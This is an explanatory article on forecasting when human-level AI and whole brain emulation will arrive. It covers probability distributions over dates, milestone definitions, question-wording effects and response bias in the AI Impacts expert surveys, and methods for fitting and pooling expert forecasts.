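# Forecasting when human-level AI and whole brain emulation will arrive

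## What does it mean to put a probability on an arrival date?

Researchers have tried to predict when machines will match human abilities since the field of artificial intelligence began in the 1950s. Since the 2000s, fewer people have made similar predictions about whole brain emulation (WBE), a computer model of a particular brain, built from a scan, that works as the original does. People in the field call such predictions "timelines". Many early ones named a year. A careful forecaster now gives a probability distribution, which spreads 100% of belief over the possible outcomes, such as some on next year, some on the 2060s, and some on the technology never arriving.

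A probability on an arrival date measures how strongly the forecaster believes the technology will arrive by then. It cannot be a frequency, as it is with dice, because human-level AI will arrive once or not at all. Someone who puts 40% on arrival by 2040 should be indifferent between winning a prize if the technology arrives by then and winning the same prize if they draw a red ball from an urn where 40 of the 100 balls are red. Two well-informed people can hold different probabilities without either having made an arithmetic mistake.

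### Reading a distribution over dates

The arrival date is the first year in which some system meets a stated milestone. Forecasters usually express their beliefs about it as a cumulative distribution function (CDF), a curve that gives the probability of arrival by each year. The curve can only rise or stay level, since anything that has arrived by 2035 has also arrived by 2040. If it stands at 30% for 2035 and 45% for 2040, the probability of arrival from 2036 through 2040 is 15%. A percentile is the year when the curve reaches a given probability, so the 10th percentile is the year it reaches 10% and the median is the year it reaches 50%.

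In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) each gave percentiles for the arrival of AI that could take over a company's programming. All three work at the AI Futures Project, which publishes regular AI forecasts. As of August 2026, Eli Lifland's 10th percentile was June 2027, the median January 2030 and the 90th percentile October 2070. The median alone would not show that Lifland saw one chance in ten of arrival within about ten months, and one in ten of a wait longer than 44 years. Brendan Halstead's median was only a year earlier than Lifland's, but Halstead's 90th percentile was January 2050, two decades earlier. Daniel Kokotajlo's 90th percentile was April 2030, so Kokotajlo saw a 90% chance of arrival by a date when Lifland put the chance at roughly 50%.

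Lifland's distribution is lopsided, as most of these are, because arrival cannot happen in the past and can happen very late. In such a distribution, the mode, or most likely year, tends to fall before the median, and the mean tends to fall after it. The mean has no finite value if the forecaster allows any chance of "never". Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) built the scenario in *AI 2027* around 2027 because that was their most likely year for human-level AI. Their medians were later, at 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland. When the group released a new model at the end of 2025, several newspapers compared the old mode with the new medians, which made the delay in the forecasts look longer than it was. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) is largely a correction of that mistake.

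A median date can pass without the forecast being wrong. The August forecast, for example, gave a 50% chance that Lifland's milestone would not arrive by January 2030. If it hasn't arrived by then, the forecaster drops the probability assigned to the years that have passed and rescales the rest to add up to 100%. The new median is the date by which the original forecast gave a 75% chance of arrival. The median therefore moves later as time passes without the milestone, even if the forecaster learns nothing else.

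### What a forecaster has to state

"AI by 2040, 60%" becomes a forecast only when someone specifies what is supposed to arrive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, lists six events that people may have in mind when they talk about timelines, including the first system with some particular ability, the first impact on the physical world, and the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. These events could happen years apart.

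"Artificial general intelligence" (AGI) means AI roughly as capable as people across most mental work, but every forecaster defines it differently. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines it as a commercial system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The institute then asked when more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. This gives the question a clear way to be settled, but the answer depends on the panel's opinion rather than directly on what the system can do.

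A definition can also be too strict in some ways and too loose in others. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* makes this criticism of the definition on Metaculus, a forecasting website. That definition requires skill with robots, which remote office work does not need. Because it does not require the ability to handle long projects or produce new scientific ideas, a system could meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

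A forecast's conditions matter as much as its milestone. Conditional forecasts usually assume that the technology is possible, that nobody deliberately slows it down, or that no catastrophe stops research. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues told respondents to one question to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption" and to "think feasibility, not adoption", so a machine counts once it could do the work, whether or not anyone employs it.

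Professional forecasters also sometimes fail to state their assumptions clearly. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead admitted that they had never been clear about slowdowns. Their supplementary material implied that their forecasts allowed for slowdowns, but some of the three were explicitly assuming that none would occur. Their forecasts now assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible.

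An unconditional forecast is the average of the conditional forecasts, weighted by the probability of each condition. For example, a forecaster might give arrival by 2030 a 60% chance if nobody slows AI down and a 10% chance if somebody does, and think a slowdown is 30% likely. The forecaster's overall probability of arrival by 2030 is then 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10%, or 45%.

The chance of "never" works in the same way, and people forget it more often. Suppose a forecaster gives a hypothetical technology an 80% chance of ever arriving and a median arrival date of 2050 if it does. The chance of arrival by 2050 is then 0.8 × 50% = 40%. For the overall chance to reach 50%, the conditional probability has to reach 62.5%, since 0.8 × 62.5% = 50%. If the conditional probability reaches 75% by 2070, a straight line between 2050 and 2070 puts the unconditional median at about 2060, ten years after the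 conditional median.

In general, if *p* is the chance that the technology ever arrives and *G(t)* is the CDF given that it does, the unconditional CDF is

*F(t) = p × G(t)*.

This curve levels off at *p*, so a forecaster who puts *p* below one half has no median date. Under the same formula, the probability that the technology will ever arrive falls as years pass without it. The forecaster in the example put 40% on years after 2050 and 20% on "never", so if 2050 passes without arrival, the chance that it ever arrives drops from 80% to two thirds.

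The Forecasting Research Institute got answers similar to the invented ones in spring 2026. Its median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming the panel does agree by then, the expert medians were a 25% chance of AGI by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying each by 80% gives unconditional chances of 20%, 40% and 60%. That puts the unconditional median in the late 2050s, although the institute's own heading gives 2050.

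That multiplication is rough, because the 80% and the 2050 are both medians across people and may come from different people. Suppose three experts put the chance of arrival this century at 30%, 80% and 90%, and the chance that it comes by 2050, if it comes this century, at 90%, 20% and 50%. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But multiplying each expert's own two figures gives chances of arrival by 2050 of 27%, 16% and 45%, and their median is 27%.

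### The main milestones

Five milestones for AI come up repeatedly. The AI Futures Project defined the first three below, and Grace and colleagues use the last two in their surveys of AI researchers.

| Milestone | It arrives when |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | a company would do better with the AI than with a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI |
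| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks |
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers |
| Full automation of labour (FAOL) | people could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than humans |

AC and SAR concern work inside AI companies. Both are defined by a choice that a company would make, which avoids listing every skill involved, but outsiders may have trouble telling when the company would make it. TED-AI covers all mental work and is what the AI Futures Project means by AGI. HLMI also covers physical work, such as wiring a house, and requires the machine to be cheaper than human workers.

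FAOL comes last because survey respondents gave it the latest date. It is not obviously harder than HLMI, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Grace and colleagues were surprised that their 2023 respondents gave a median date of 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL. Different respondents answered the two questions, so no one person necessarily held both dates.

One person can still give very different dates for different milestones. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Lifland gave a median of mid-2032 for AC. About a month later, according to the AI Futures Project, his median for TED-AI was January 2035. Someone who expects robots to improve slowly could put AC in 2028 and HLMI in 2055 without contradiction. The only logical constraint is that if meeting one milestone entails meeting another, the curve for the harder one can never rise above the curve for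 the easier one.

When a forecast changes, the new number needs to be reported with its milestone and condition. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say their forecasts moved sharply earlier in November. They now expect SAR, likely in 2027, if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown, but give only a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. Summarizing this as "they predict superhuman AI in 2027" would confuse the two milestones and omit the condition.

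### Whole brain emulation as a separate target

Developers train today's leading AI systems by repeatedly adjusting the internal numbers of a large artificial network until its outputs are good. They do not need to know how a human brain does the same job, and the resulting system is not a copy of any person.

An emulation would start from one particular brain. Researchers would have to preserve or image it in extremely fine detail and use the images to map which neurons connect to which. This map, called a connectome, does not by itself show how strongly each connection acts or how each cell responds to its inputs, so researchers would also need good models of living neurons and a computer able to run the whole emulation.

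Trained AI already does useful work, and forecasters can track its performance from year to year. A whole brain emulation, by contrast, needs all of its parts at once, so its arrival date depends on the part that takes longest to develop. An emulation forecast also needs to specify whose brain is emulated (a fly's, a mouse's, or a person's), how fast the model has to run, and what test would show that it works as the original does. The probability of "never" may also be higher for emulation than for trained AI, because a forecaster can think emulation is possible and still doubt that anyone will pay for it once trained AI does the same work.

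The two dates are also not independent. Capable AI might do much of the neuroscience, in which case WBE would arrive sooner if SAR came early.

### Keeping score

Forecasters are well calibrated if the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Calibration alone shows little skill, since a person can achieve it by quoting the long-run average for everything. Scoring rules also reward accuracy.

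The most common scoring rule is the Brier score. It is the average, over a set of yes-or-no questions, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecaster with perfect foresight scores 0, and one who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25. Someone who puts 80% on arrival by 2030 gets 0.04 if it arrives by then and 0.64 if it does not. Exaggerating makes the expected score worse, because someone who believes the probability is 70% can expect 0.21 by saying so and 0.25 by claiming 90%.

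A cumulative distribution function gives a yes-or-no forecast for each year about whether the technology will have arrived by then, so scoring can begin before it arrives. But these forecasts all concern a single arrival, and nobody can judge calibration from one event. Evidence about a forecaster's skill has to come mostly from other questions that resolve sooner. Conditional forecasts can be scored only if their conditions hold. If governments slow AI down, even a bad forecast that assumed no slowdown goes unscored.

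### Where the probabilities come from

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists expert surveys, prediction markets, models based on computing power, and scenario analysis as the main methods. A slightly different grouping is more convenient for producing a distribution over dates.

The oldest approach is to ask people, through surveys of researchers, panels of practised forecasters, or betting markets. In the largest surveys, each respondent gives three years, each paired with a probability, as Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*. An analyst then has to fit a probability curve to each person's answers and merge the curves, and both steps involve judgement.

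A forecaster using base rates ignores the details of AI and asks how often comparable things have happened. If ambitious research goals succeeded at a rate of 1% a year, the chance of success within 20 years would be about 18%. The main difficulty is deciding what counts as comparable.

Extrapolation extends a measured trend until it crosses a threshold. The AI Futures Project gives a deliberately crude example. In late 2025 the leading AI companies' revenue was around $20 billion a year and growing about 4.1-fold annually. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, the majority of world output, around the end of 2031. The forecasters call this partly silly, because every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off, but they give it some weight. The threshold is also hard to choose, because nobody knows what level of revenue would correspond to AGI.

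In a simulation, the modeller tries to represent the causes behind the trend, such as spending on chips, better algorithms, and AI's own contribution to research. In the Monte Carlo method, the modeller draws each uncertain input at random from a plausible range, runs the model, records the arrival date, and repeats this many times. The recorded dates form the distribution. Running the model once with every input at its median is quicker, but the resulting date can differ noticeably from the median of all the runs.

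Even the full set of runs covers only the uncertainty the modeller thought to include. Lifland's model gave a median AC date of late 2030 and a 90th percentile of 2062. Lifland moved these dates to mid-2032 and 2085, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and for training data shortages, which the model left out.

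## What do surveys of AI researchers show, and how much depends on the wording?

In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists when machines would reach the intelligence of an adult human. The median answer was about 50 years, or around 2022. Others later ran similar surveys, and by January 2015 AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, knew of twelve such surveys.

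Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran the best known of these in 2012 and 2013. They wrote to about 550 people in four groups: the audiences of two conferences, the members of a Greek AI society, and 100 of the most cited authors in the field. About 170 (31%) replied. The median date for a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" was 2040 overall and 2050 among the most cited authors. Müller and Bostrom used the term for a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. AI Impacts later used the same term but set a much higher bar, covering every task.

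Katja Grace of AI Impacts has since led four larger surveys, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, with almost the same questions each time. Grace's team writes to every author it can reach who has recently published at certain leading venues. In 2016 and 2022 these were the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS and ICML, and in 2023 the team added four more venues.

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL |
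|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

Each date is the year in which the average of the respondents' fitted curves reaches 50%.

AI Impacts repeated its survey of researchers in December 2024 but did not publish the report until September 2026. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 researchers took part. Their median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054, though Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in the month the report came out. Respondents in 2023 had put the same milestone at around 2050, so researchers did not see it as any closer after another year of progress.

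The 2023 survey is three years old, so its forecasts reflect what researchers thought then. It is still the best source on how question wording affects the answers, because AI Impacts published the individual responses and others have reanalysed them.

### The thirteen-year jump

The HLMI date moved by one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, and by thirteen years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Between the last two surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and two open letters about the dangers of AI drew wide attention.

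The jump was probably a real change of opinion. The questions had stayed the same, so their wording could not have caused it. Grace and colleagues had invited authors from more venues, but they found that this made no notable difference to the answers. They also asked about HLMI in two ways, one of which always draws later dates. Even that version gave 34 years in 2023, compared with a combined figure of 37 the year before.

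It is less clear what respondents had changed their minds about. The date for a 10% chance of HLMI moved only from 2029 to 2027. Grace and colleagues also asked in both years about 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry. The dates for these moved earlier by one year on average, and eleven moved later. Respondents already expected most of the tasks within ten years, so those dates had less room to fall. Still, if people worked out their HLMI date from their expectations for particular tasks, a thirteen-year drop should have come with larger changes in the task dates. It seems more likely that a year of striking products had changed their general sense of how far away human-level AI was.

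The FAOL date fell by 48 years over the same period, to 2116. In 2022 it had stood 26 years later than in 2016.

### Asking for a year and asking for a probability

Grace and colleagues split their respondents at random into two halves. One half saw three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and estimated in how many years HLMI would be that likely. The other half saw three periods (10, 20 and 40 years) and estimated how likely HLMI was within each. Both sets of answers give points on a curve showing the probability of HLMI over time. Because the split was random, the two halves' curves should be nearly the same.

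They were far apart. Adamczewski gives the raw answers from 2023, before any curve fitting:

| Question about HLMI | Median answer | Middle 70% of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 years | 2 to 20 years |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 years | 7 to 50 years |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 years | 15 to 100 years |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% to 50% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 4% to 75% |
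| Chance within 40 years | 50% | 10% to 95% |

Researchers asked when the chance of HLMI would reach 50% typically said in 20 years, or 2043. Those asked for the chance within 20 years typically said 30%, and their median answer reached 50% only at 40 years, or 2063. The answers differed even more for later dates. The first group thought HLMI 90% likely within 50 years, only 10 years after the point at which the second group thought it 50% likely.

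Adamczewski found that asking for a year rather than a probability produced earlier forecasts of when machines could do the job of a retail salesperson, as it did for HLMI. Among people asked for a probability, the median answer was a 50% chance by 2043. Among those asked for a year, about 85% put the 50% chance at 2043 or earlier.

Psychologists have known for decades that the wording of a question can change the answer. Grace and colleagues expected this, so they used both wordings. They do not know which is more accurate, and they give the two equal weight, which produces the 2047 date reported in headlines.

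One likely cause is how the two wordings handle "never". Asking for the year when the chance reaches 90% assumes that there is such a year, so someone who doubts that machines will ever do everything has no accurate answer to give. For a 50% chance of FAOL, the median answer was 70 years but the mean was about 784,000 years, evidently because a few people entered enormous numbers. Other doubters may have entered an ordinary number like 50 or 100, which hides their doubt. With the other wording, doubters can express their doubt by answering 0% or 10%.

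Another possibility is that respondents take a hint from the years in the question. Someone who sees 10, 20 and 40 years may assume that these are sensible periods to ask about and raise their probabilities gradually across them. Nearly all the figures in the table are round, as we would expect if people were picking plausible numbers rather than reporting a worked-out view. AI Impacts could test this by offering different respondents different sets of years. If the answers followed the years offered, the hint would explain much of how people answer.

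Most respondents probably had only a loose impression that HLMI was some decades off and turned it into numbers on the spot. If they had already had a probability curve in mind, their answers to the two questions would have matched. They also had little time, as the opening page of AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) estimated about 15 minutes for the entire questionnaire and told people to "just give us your current best guesses".

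The 2023 survey had four times as many respondents as the 2022 survey, so it estimated the average answer much more precisely, but the gap between the wordings did not change. Respondents also disagreed with one another under a single wording, with the middle 70% putting the chance of HLMI within 20 years anywhere from 4% to 75%. They may not have realised how widely they differed. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how far they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date of HLMI, 44% answered "not much" and only 10% "a lot".

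### Asking about tasks and asking about occupations

The second wording effect is larger. It appears when researchers have to date the automation of all occupations (FAOL) and not that of all tasks (HLMI). A random 774 respondents answered the FAOL question in 2023 and another 1,714 answered the HLMI one. These are the median raw answers to the questions that both groups faced:

| Question | HLMI | FAOL |
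|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 years | 40 years |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 years | 70 years |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 years | 100 years |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |

An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so HLMI should bring FAOL with it, or very nearly. Yet respondents gave FAOL only about one fifteenth of the chance they gave HLMI of arriving within 20 years. The 2016 and 2022 surveys found the same inconsistency, with more than 60 years between the combined dates for HLMI and FAOL each time.

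Grace and colleagues say they do not know why, but they offer several possible reasons. One is that only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so those who answered about FAOL may have allowed for wars and other disasters. This difference cannot account for much of the gap. Even if a disaster would rule out full automation for the whole 20 years, respondents would have to think one about 93% likely for their estimate to fall from 30% to 2%.

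A second explanation, which seems more promising, is that earlier questions had led respondents to think about a hard occupation. Before the FAOL question, they had to estimate when four jobs would be automated (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and then name an existing occupation that would be among the last. FAOL arrives only when the hardest occupation is automated. People who are asked about "every task" may think of a typical task instead. Many respondents also seem to have named an occupation close to their own. The most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, ahead of the sciences with 77 and health care with 56.

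Respondents may also have read more into the word "occupation" than the definition allowed. Both questions told them to consider feasibility, not adoption, but an occupation has employers, customers and often a licence, so they could easily have started thinking about whether people would let a machine do the job. Some may have pictured physical work when they thought of occupations but not tasks. Grace and colleagues consider both misreadings possible, based on trials in which people thought aloud as they answered the questions.

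The later dates may deserve more trust if the occupation questions made people think harder. They may deserve less if respondents focused on the hardest job and overlooked how quickly machines might learn it once they could do the rest, or if they estimated when jobs would be automated rather than when they could be. The answers alone don't show which group came closer to its own considered view. Finding out would require asking the same people both questions, pointing out the conflict, and seeing which answer they abandoned.

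Adamczewski found that news reports and other writing cite the HLMI result far more often than the FAOL one, though Grace and colleagues give them equal prominence. Adamczewski prefers to merge the two questions and, using a different averaging method, gets a 50% date of 2073. The same 2023 survey can therefore yield 2047, 2073 or 2116, and readers who are given only the first date can't tell that it depends on the choice of question and method.

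### Who replied, and who did not

Critics of the surveys have mostly objected to the response rate. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that the team found addresses for 20,066 authors, that 18,459 of the addresses worked, and that 2,778 people answered at least one question. The critics worry that the 15% who replied hold different views from the 85% who did not.

In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, from October 2025, Grace replies that a 15% response rate is normal or better for a survey of this kind. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but rates fell as the mailing list grew, to around 10% for lists of more than 20,000. Another recent survey of AI researchers got 4%. After a trial with about 1,000 paid and 1,000 unpaid invitations, Grace's team offered everyone $50. The invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, to reduce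 self-selection by people with strong views about AI risk.

Grace also responds to the concern that people who quit partway through skewed the results. Of those who answered any question, 95% reached the end. Even if everyone who quit had held the same extreme view, the median could have shifted by only a few percentiles. This argument is strong, but it doesn't apply to the people who never started. When 85% of a group is missing, the true median could in principle be anything, so trusting the result requires evidence that the missing people resemble those who responded.

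The team looked up details of many people who had not replied and found that women took part at about 66% of the overall rate, authors with more than 1,000 citations at 69%, and people who had studied in Asia as undergraduates at 84%. The last group matters most for dates, because its members expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. If they had taken part at the overall rate, the survey would have given a slightly earlier date.

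Grace's best evidence against serious bias concerns the danger of AI, not its timing. Respondents who had hardly thought about the effects of superhuman machines gave the same median chance of human extinction or a similar disaster, 5%, as the whole sample. That result is therefore unlikely to be due to worried researchers replying at a higher rate. The FAQ makes no such comparison for the HLMI date, where the obvious suspicion is that people who find the subject exciting, and expect HLMI soon, were more willing to take a 15-minute survey.

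A commenter in the online discussion *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* points out that the largest measured differences in response rates, such as those between junior and senior authors, made one group about 1.5 times as likely to reply as the other, and argues that differences of opinion are unlikely to have had a stronger effect. If people who expected HLMI early were 1.5 times as likely to reply as people who expected it late, the half of respondents who named a year about 20 years away or sooner for a 50% chance of HLMI would represent only 40% of the field. The true median would then be somewhat later, probably between 20 and 30 years. That would be a real error, but smaller than the 20-year gap between answers to the two wordings of the HLMI question, or the 50-year gap between answers about tasks and answers about occupations.

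Even if everyone invited to a survey responded, the choice of whom to invite could still bias the results. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that such surveys may over-represent people who are optimistic about the field. People who doubt that AI will get far are indeed less likely to make a career of it. Grace and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers who know the technology are not necessarily skilled at forecasting.

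Conference authors' views also vary with where they work. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Those in universities were more sceptical than those at the leading AI companies that AI could speed up its own development explosively. Twenty-five interviews are too few to measure the size of the difference, and a researcher can doubt explosive growth without expecting HLMI to arrive late. But academics were among the groups more likely to fill in the 2023 survey, so if they also expect HLMI later, their higher response rate made the survey's forecast later. The company researchers may know more about the newest systems, but they also have money and reputations tied to rapid progress, and a survey of opinions cannot separate the effect of knowledge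 from that of self-interest.

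## How are many experts' answers combined into one probability curve?

The 2047 date for HLMI comes from the answers of 1,714 people, each of whom paired three years with three probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, averaged all the curves year by year, and took the year in which the average reached 50%.

Before fitting any curves, the researchers removed 555 answers, given by 206 people across all the questions about dates, in which the probabilities fell over time. This is impossible for a cumulative curve. They also replaced "never" with 100 million years, and found that the size of that number did not affect the results.

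Half the respondents named years and half named probabilities, so an analyst can't average raw answers such as "20 years" and "30%". Once each person has a full curve, the analyst can compare everyone's probability for the same year.

### Fitting a curve to three points

Grace and colleagues used gamma distributions, a family of curves that start at zero and trail off to the right, as waiting times often do. A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, one for its shape and one for its stretch along the time axis, so it can be made to pass through two points but usually not a third. If a respondent gives 10 years for a 10% chance and 20 years for a 50% chance, only one gamma curve passes through both points, and it reaches 90% at about 35 years. If the respondent's answer for 90% was 100 years, no gamma curve can match all three answers.

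The software therefore has to look for the closest fit, and the result depends on how it measures error. The survey team used squared error, which is the sum of the squared gaps between the stated and fitted probabilities at each point. Adamczewski found that this often produced a curve that fitted two points almost exactly but missed the third, which was always the 10% or the 90% answer.

This happens because a curve can overshoot a 90% answer by at most ten percentage points, which adds at most 0.1² = 0.01 to the squared error. Fitting 60% where the respondent said 50% adds just as much. In one of Adamczewski's examples, a respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years and the fitted curve gave more than 99.9%. The fit changed the respondent's odds from 9 to 1 to about 7,000 to 1, but this added only 0.01 to the squared error.

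Adamczewski recommends log loss instead. If *p* is the stated probability and *q* the fitted one, the log loss at each point is

*−[p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q)]*.

As *q* approaches 100%, log(1 − *q*) falls without limit, so the loss becomes very large unless the respondent was certain. Even a perfect fit has some log loss. Counting only the loss above that minimum, the 150-year example adds more than 25 times as much as fitting 60% in place of 50%. With this measure, the software no longer produces curves that fit the outer answers badly.

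Adamczewski also tried more flexible curves that pass through all three points exactly. Neither change made much difference to the pooled result, even though squared error had produced extremely poor fits for more than 15% of respondents. He says he does not fully understand why. It is probably partly because averaging dilutes the errors. If the fitted curves raised a 90% answer to 100% in the same year for 15% of respondents, the mean would rise by only 1.5 percentage points.

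Every gamma curve eventually approaches 100%, so even a better-fitting one cannot represent a respondent who thinks the technology may never arrive. Respondents asked for probabilities of FAOL gave none for periods longer than 50 years, so their curves beyond that point come entirely from the shape the analyst chose.

### Three ways to pool

Suppose three experts put the chance of arrival by 2040 at 2%, 10% and 90%. The mean is 34%, and the median, or middle answer, is 10%.

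To take the geometric mean of odds, the analyst first converts each probability *p* to odds, *p*/(1 − *p*). The three answers become 2/98, 10/90 and 90/10, or about 0.0204, 0.111 and 9. Their product is about 0.0204, and the cube root of that is 0.273. Converting back to a probability gives 0.273/1.273, or about 21%. To pool whole curves, the analyst repeats the chosen calculation for every year.

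Changing one answer at a time shows how differently the rules respond to extremes:

| Three experts' answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, 10%, 90% | 34% | 10% | 21% |
| 0.1%, 10%, 90% | 33% | 10% | 9% |
| 2%, 10%, 99.9% | 37% | 10% | 57% |
| 0%, 10%, 90% | 33% | 10% | 0% |

The mean makes sense if one of the experts has the right distribution and nobody can tell which. Shandross, Howerton and colleagues (2026), in *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health*, interpret it this way, treating each expert's weight as the chance that their forecast is the true one. An online essay, *Average probabilities, not log odds*, defends the mean on the same grounds and adds that a single unreliable source can't move it far. With 1,714 respondents, one person can shift it by at most 0.06 percentage points. But a small group with high answers can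 dominate the mean when the true probability is tiny. One commenter on the essay imagines nine people who put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and a tenth person who says 1 in 10. The mean is about 1 in 100, which would make a ticket seem well worth buying.

The geometric mean of odds treats extreme answers as signs of strong evidence. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) describes it as averaging the experts' evidence, and someone who says 0.1% is claiming much stronger evidence against the event than someone who says 2%. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) notes that if everyone agrees how strongly a new finding bears on the question, updating each forecast and then pooling them gives the same result as pooling first and then updating. The arithmetic mean of the probabilities does not have this property.

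The rule can distort the result when there are more than two possible outcomes. Adapting an example from *Average probabilities, not log odds*, suppose three experts consider three outcomes: arrival before 2040, arrival from 2040 to 2060, and arrival later or never. Each expert gives 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the other two. By symmetry, the pooled probability of each outcome should be one third. Pooling the odds at 2040 and again at 2060 instead gives 32.5%, 35% and 32.5%, so the middle period gets a higher probability for no good reason. The distortion is small here, and I would not reject the rule for it alone.

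The more serious objection is that extreme answers in a survey may not reflect strong evidence. A researcher who has 15 minutes for the whole questionnaire and types 0% may only mean "unlikely". The median avoids this problem by ignoring how far the outer answers lie from the middle. Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023), in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, describe it as the most extreme form of trimming, in which only the middle answer keeps any weight. Using the median protects the result from careless answers, but it also discards the view of an outlier who knows something the others don't.

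### When experts know different things

None of the three rules can produce a probability outside the range of the experts' answers, though the right combined probability is sometimes outside it. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example in which two people both start at 50%, find independent evidence against a claim, and drop to 25%. Each person's evidence cuts the odds to a third, so someone with both pieces should cut the odds to a ninth and give the claim a 10% probability, but all three rules give 25%. If the two had started at 10% and risen to 25%, the right combined probability would be 50%.

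Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, show that a weighted average does not behave like a forecast based on the forecasters' combined information. They recommend "extremizing", or pushing the average further from the starting belief that the forecasters share. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) traces the problem to double counting. Each forecast already includes that belief, so averaging gives it too much weight.

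AI researchers read many of the same papers and use the same products, so most of their evidence is probably shared. Treating 1,714 answers as 1,714 independent findings would therefore produce far too much certainty. A little extremizing, which means pushing the combined forecast further from a starting belief, might still be right, but nobody knows how much the respondents' evidence overlaps or which starting belief to use.

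Theory does not settle the choice between the mean and the median either. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* (Hora, Fransen and colleagues, 2013) shows that the median is better calibrated than the mean if the experts are independent and individually well calibrated. But if the experts are overconfident and disagree, the mean can do better, because disagreement widens the averaged curve. Given the large wording effects in the AI surveys, there is little reason to think that respondents are well calibrated.

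Results from other subjects are mixed too. Shandross and colleagues report that the simple mean tends to give overly wide ranges in short-range disease forecasting. For longer-range COVID-19 predictions, where the individual models were more overconfident, a mean with the outer values trimmed did best. A commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* says that the median and the geometric mean of odds consistently beat the mean on yes-or-no questions on Metaculus. Most such questions resolve far sooner than a forecast about the 2070s, so they are weak evidence about which rule suits AI timelines.

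### Why the geometric mean of odds fails on the survey

Adamczewski could not apply the geometric mean of odds to the survey. A probability of 0 has odds of 0, which makes the pooled probability 0 regardless of the other answers, and a probability of 1 has infinite odds, which makes it 1. If one person gives 0 and another gives 1, the result is undefined. In nearly every year, many of the fitted curves are so close to 0 or 1 that a computer rounds them to exactly those values, and many respondents had entered 0% or 100% themselves.

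Computer arithmetic also adds a bias. A computer can store a number as small as 10⁻¹⁸, but it rounds 1 − 10⁻¹⁸ to exactly 1. Near-certainty that HLMI will have arrived therefore counts as infinite evidence, while equal near-certainty that it won't have arrived does not.

One repair is to replace every probability below some floor with the floor, and every probability above a matching ceiling with the ceiling. The choice of floor then largely determines the answer. Adamczewski found that, in this data, a floor of roughly 10% and a ceiling of roughly 90% gave about the same curve as the ordinary mean, so using the mean is much like ignoring how far any answer falls outside that range. He considers that severe, since the survey asked half its respondents about exactly those two probabilities.

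### What changed in the 2024 reanalysis

Adamczewski settled on the median, used the flexible curves, and merged the answers about HLMI and FAOL with equal weight. His table compares the result with curves made by the original method:

| Curve | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL merged, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

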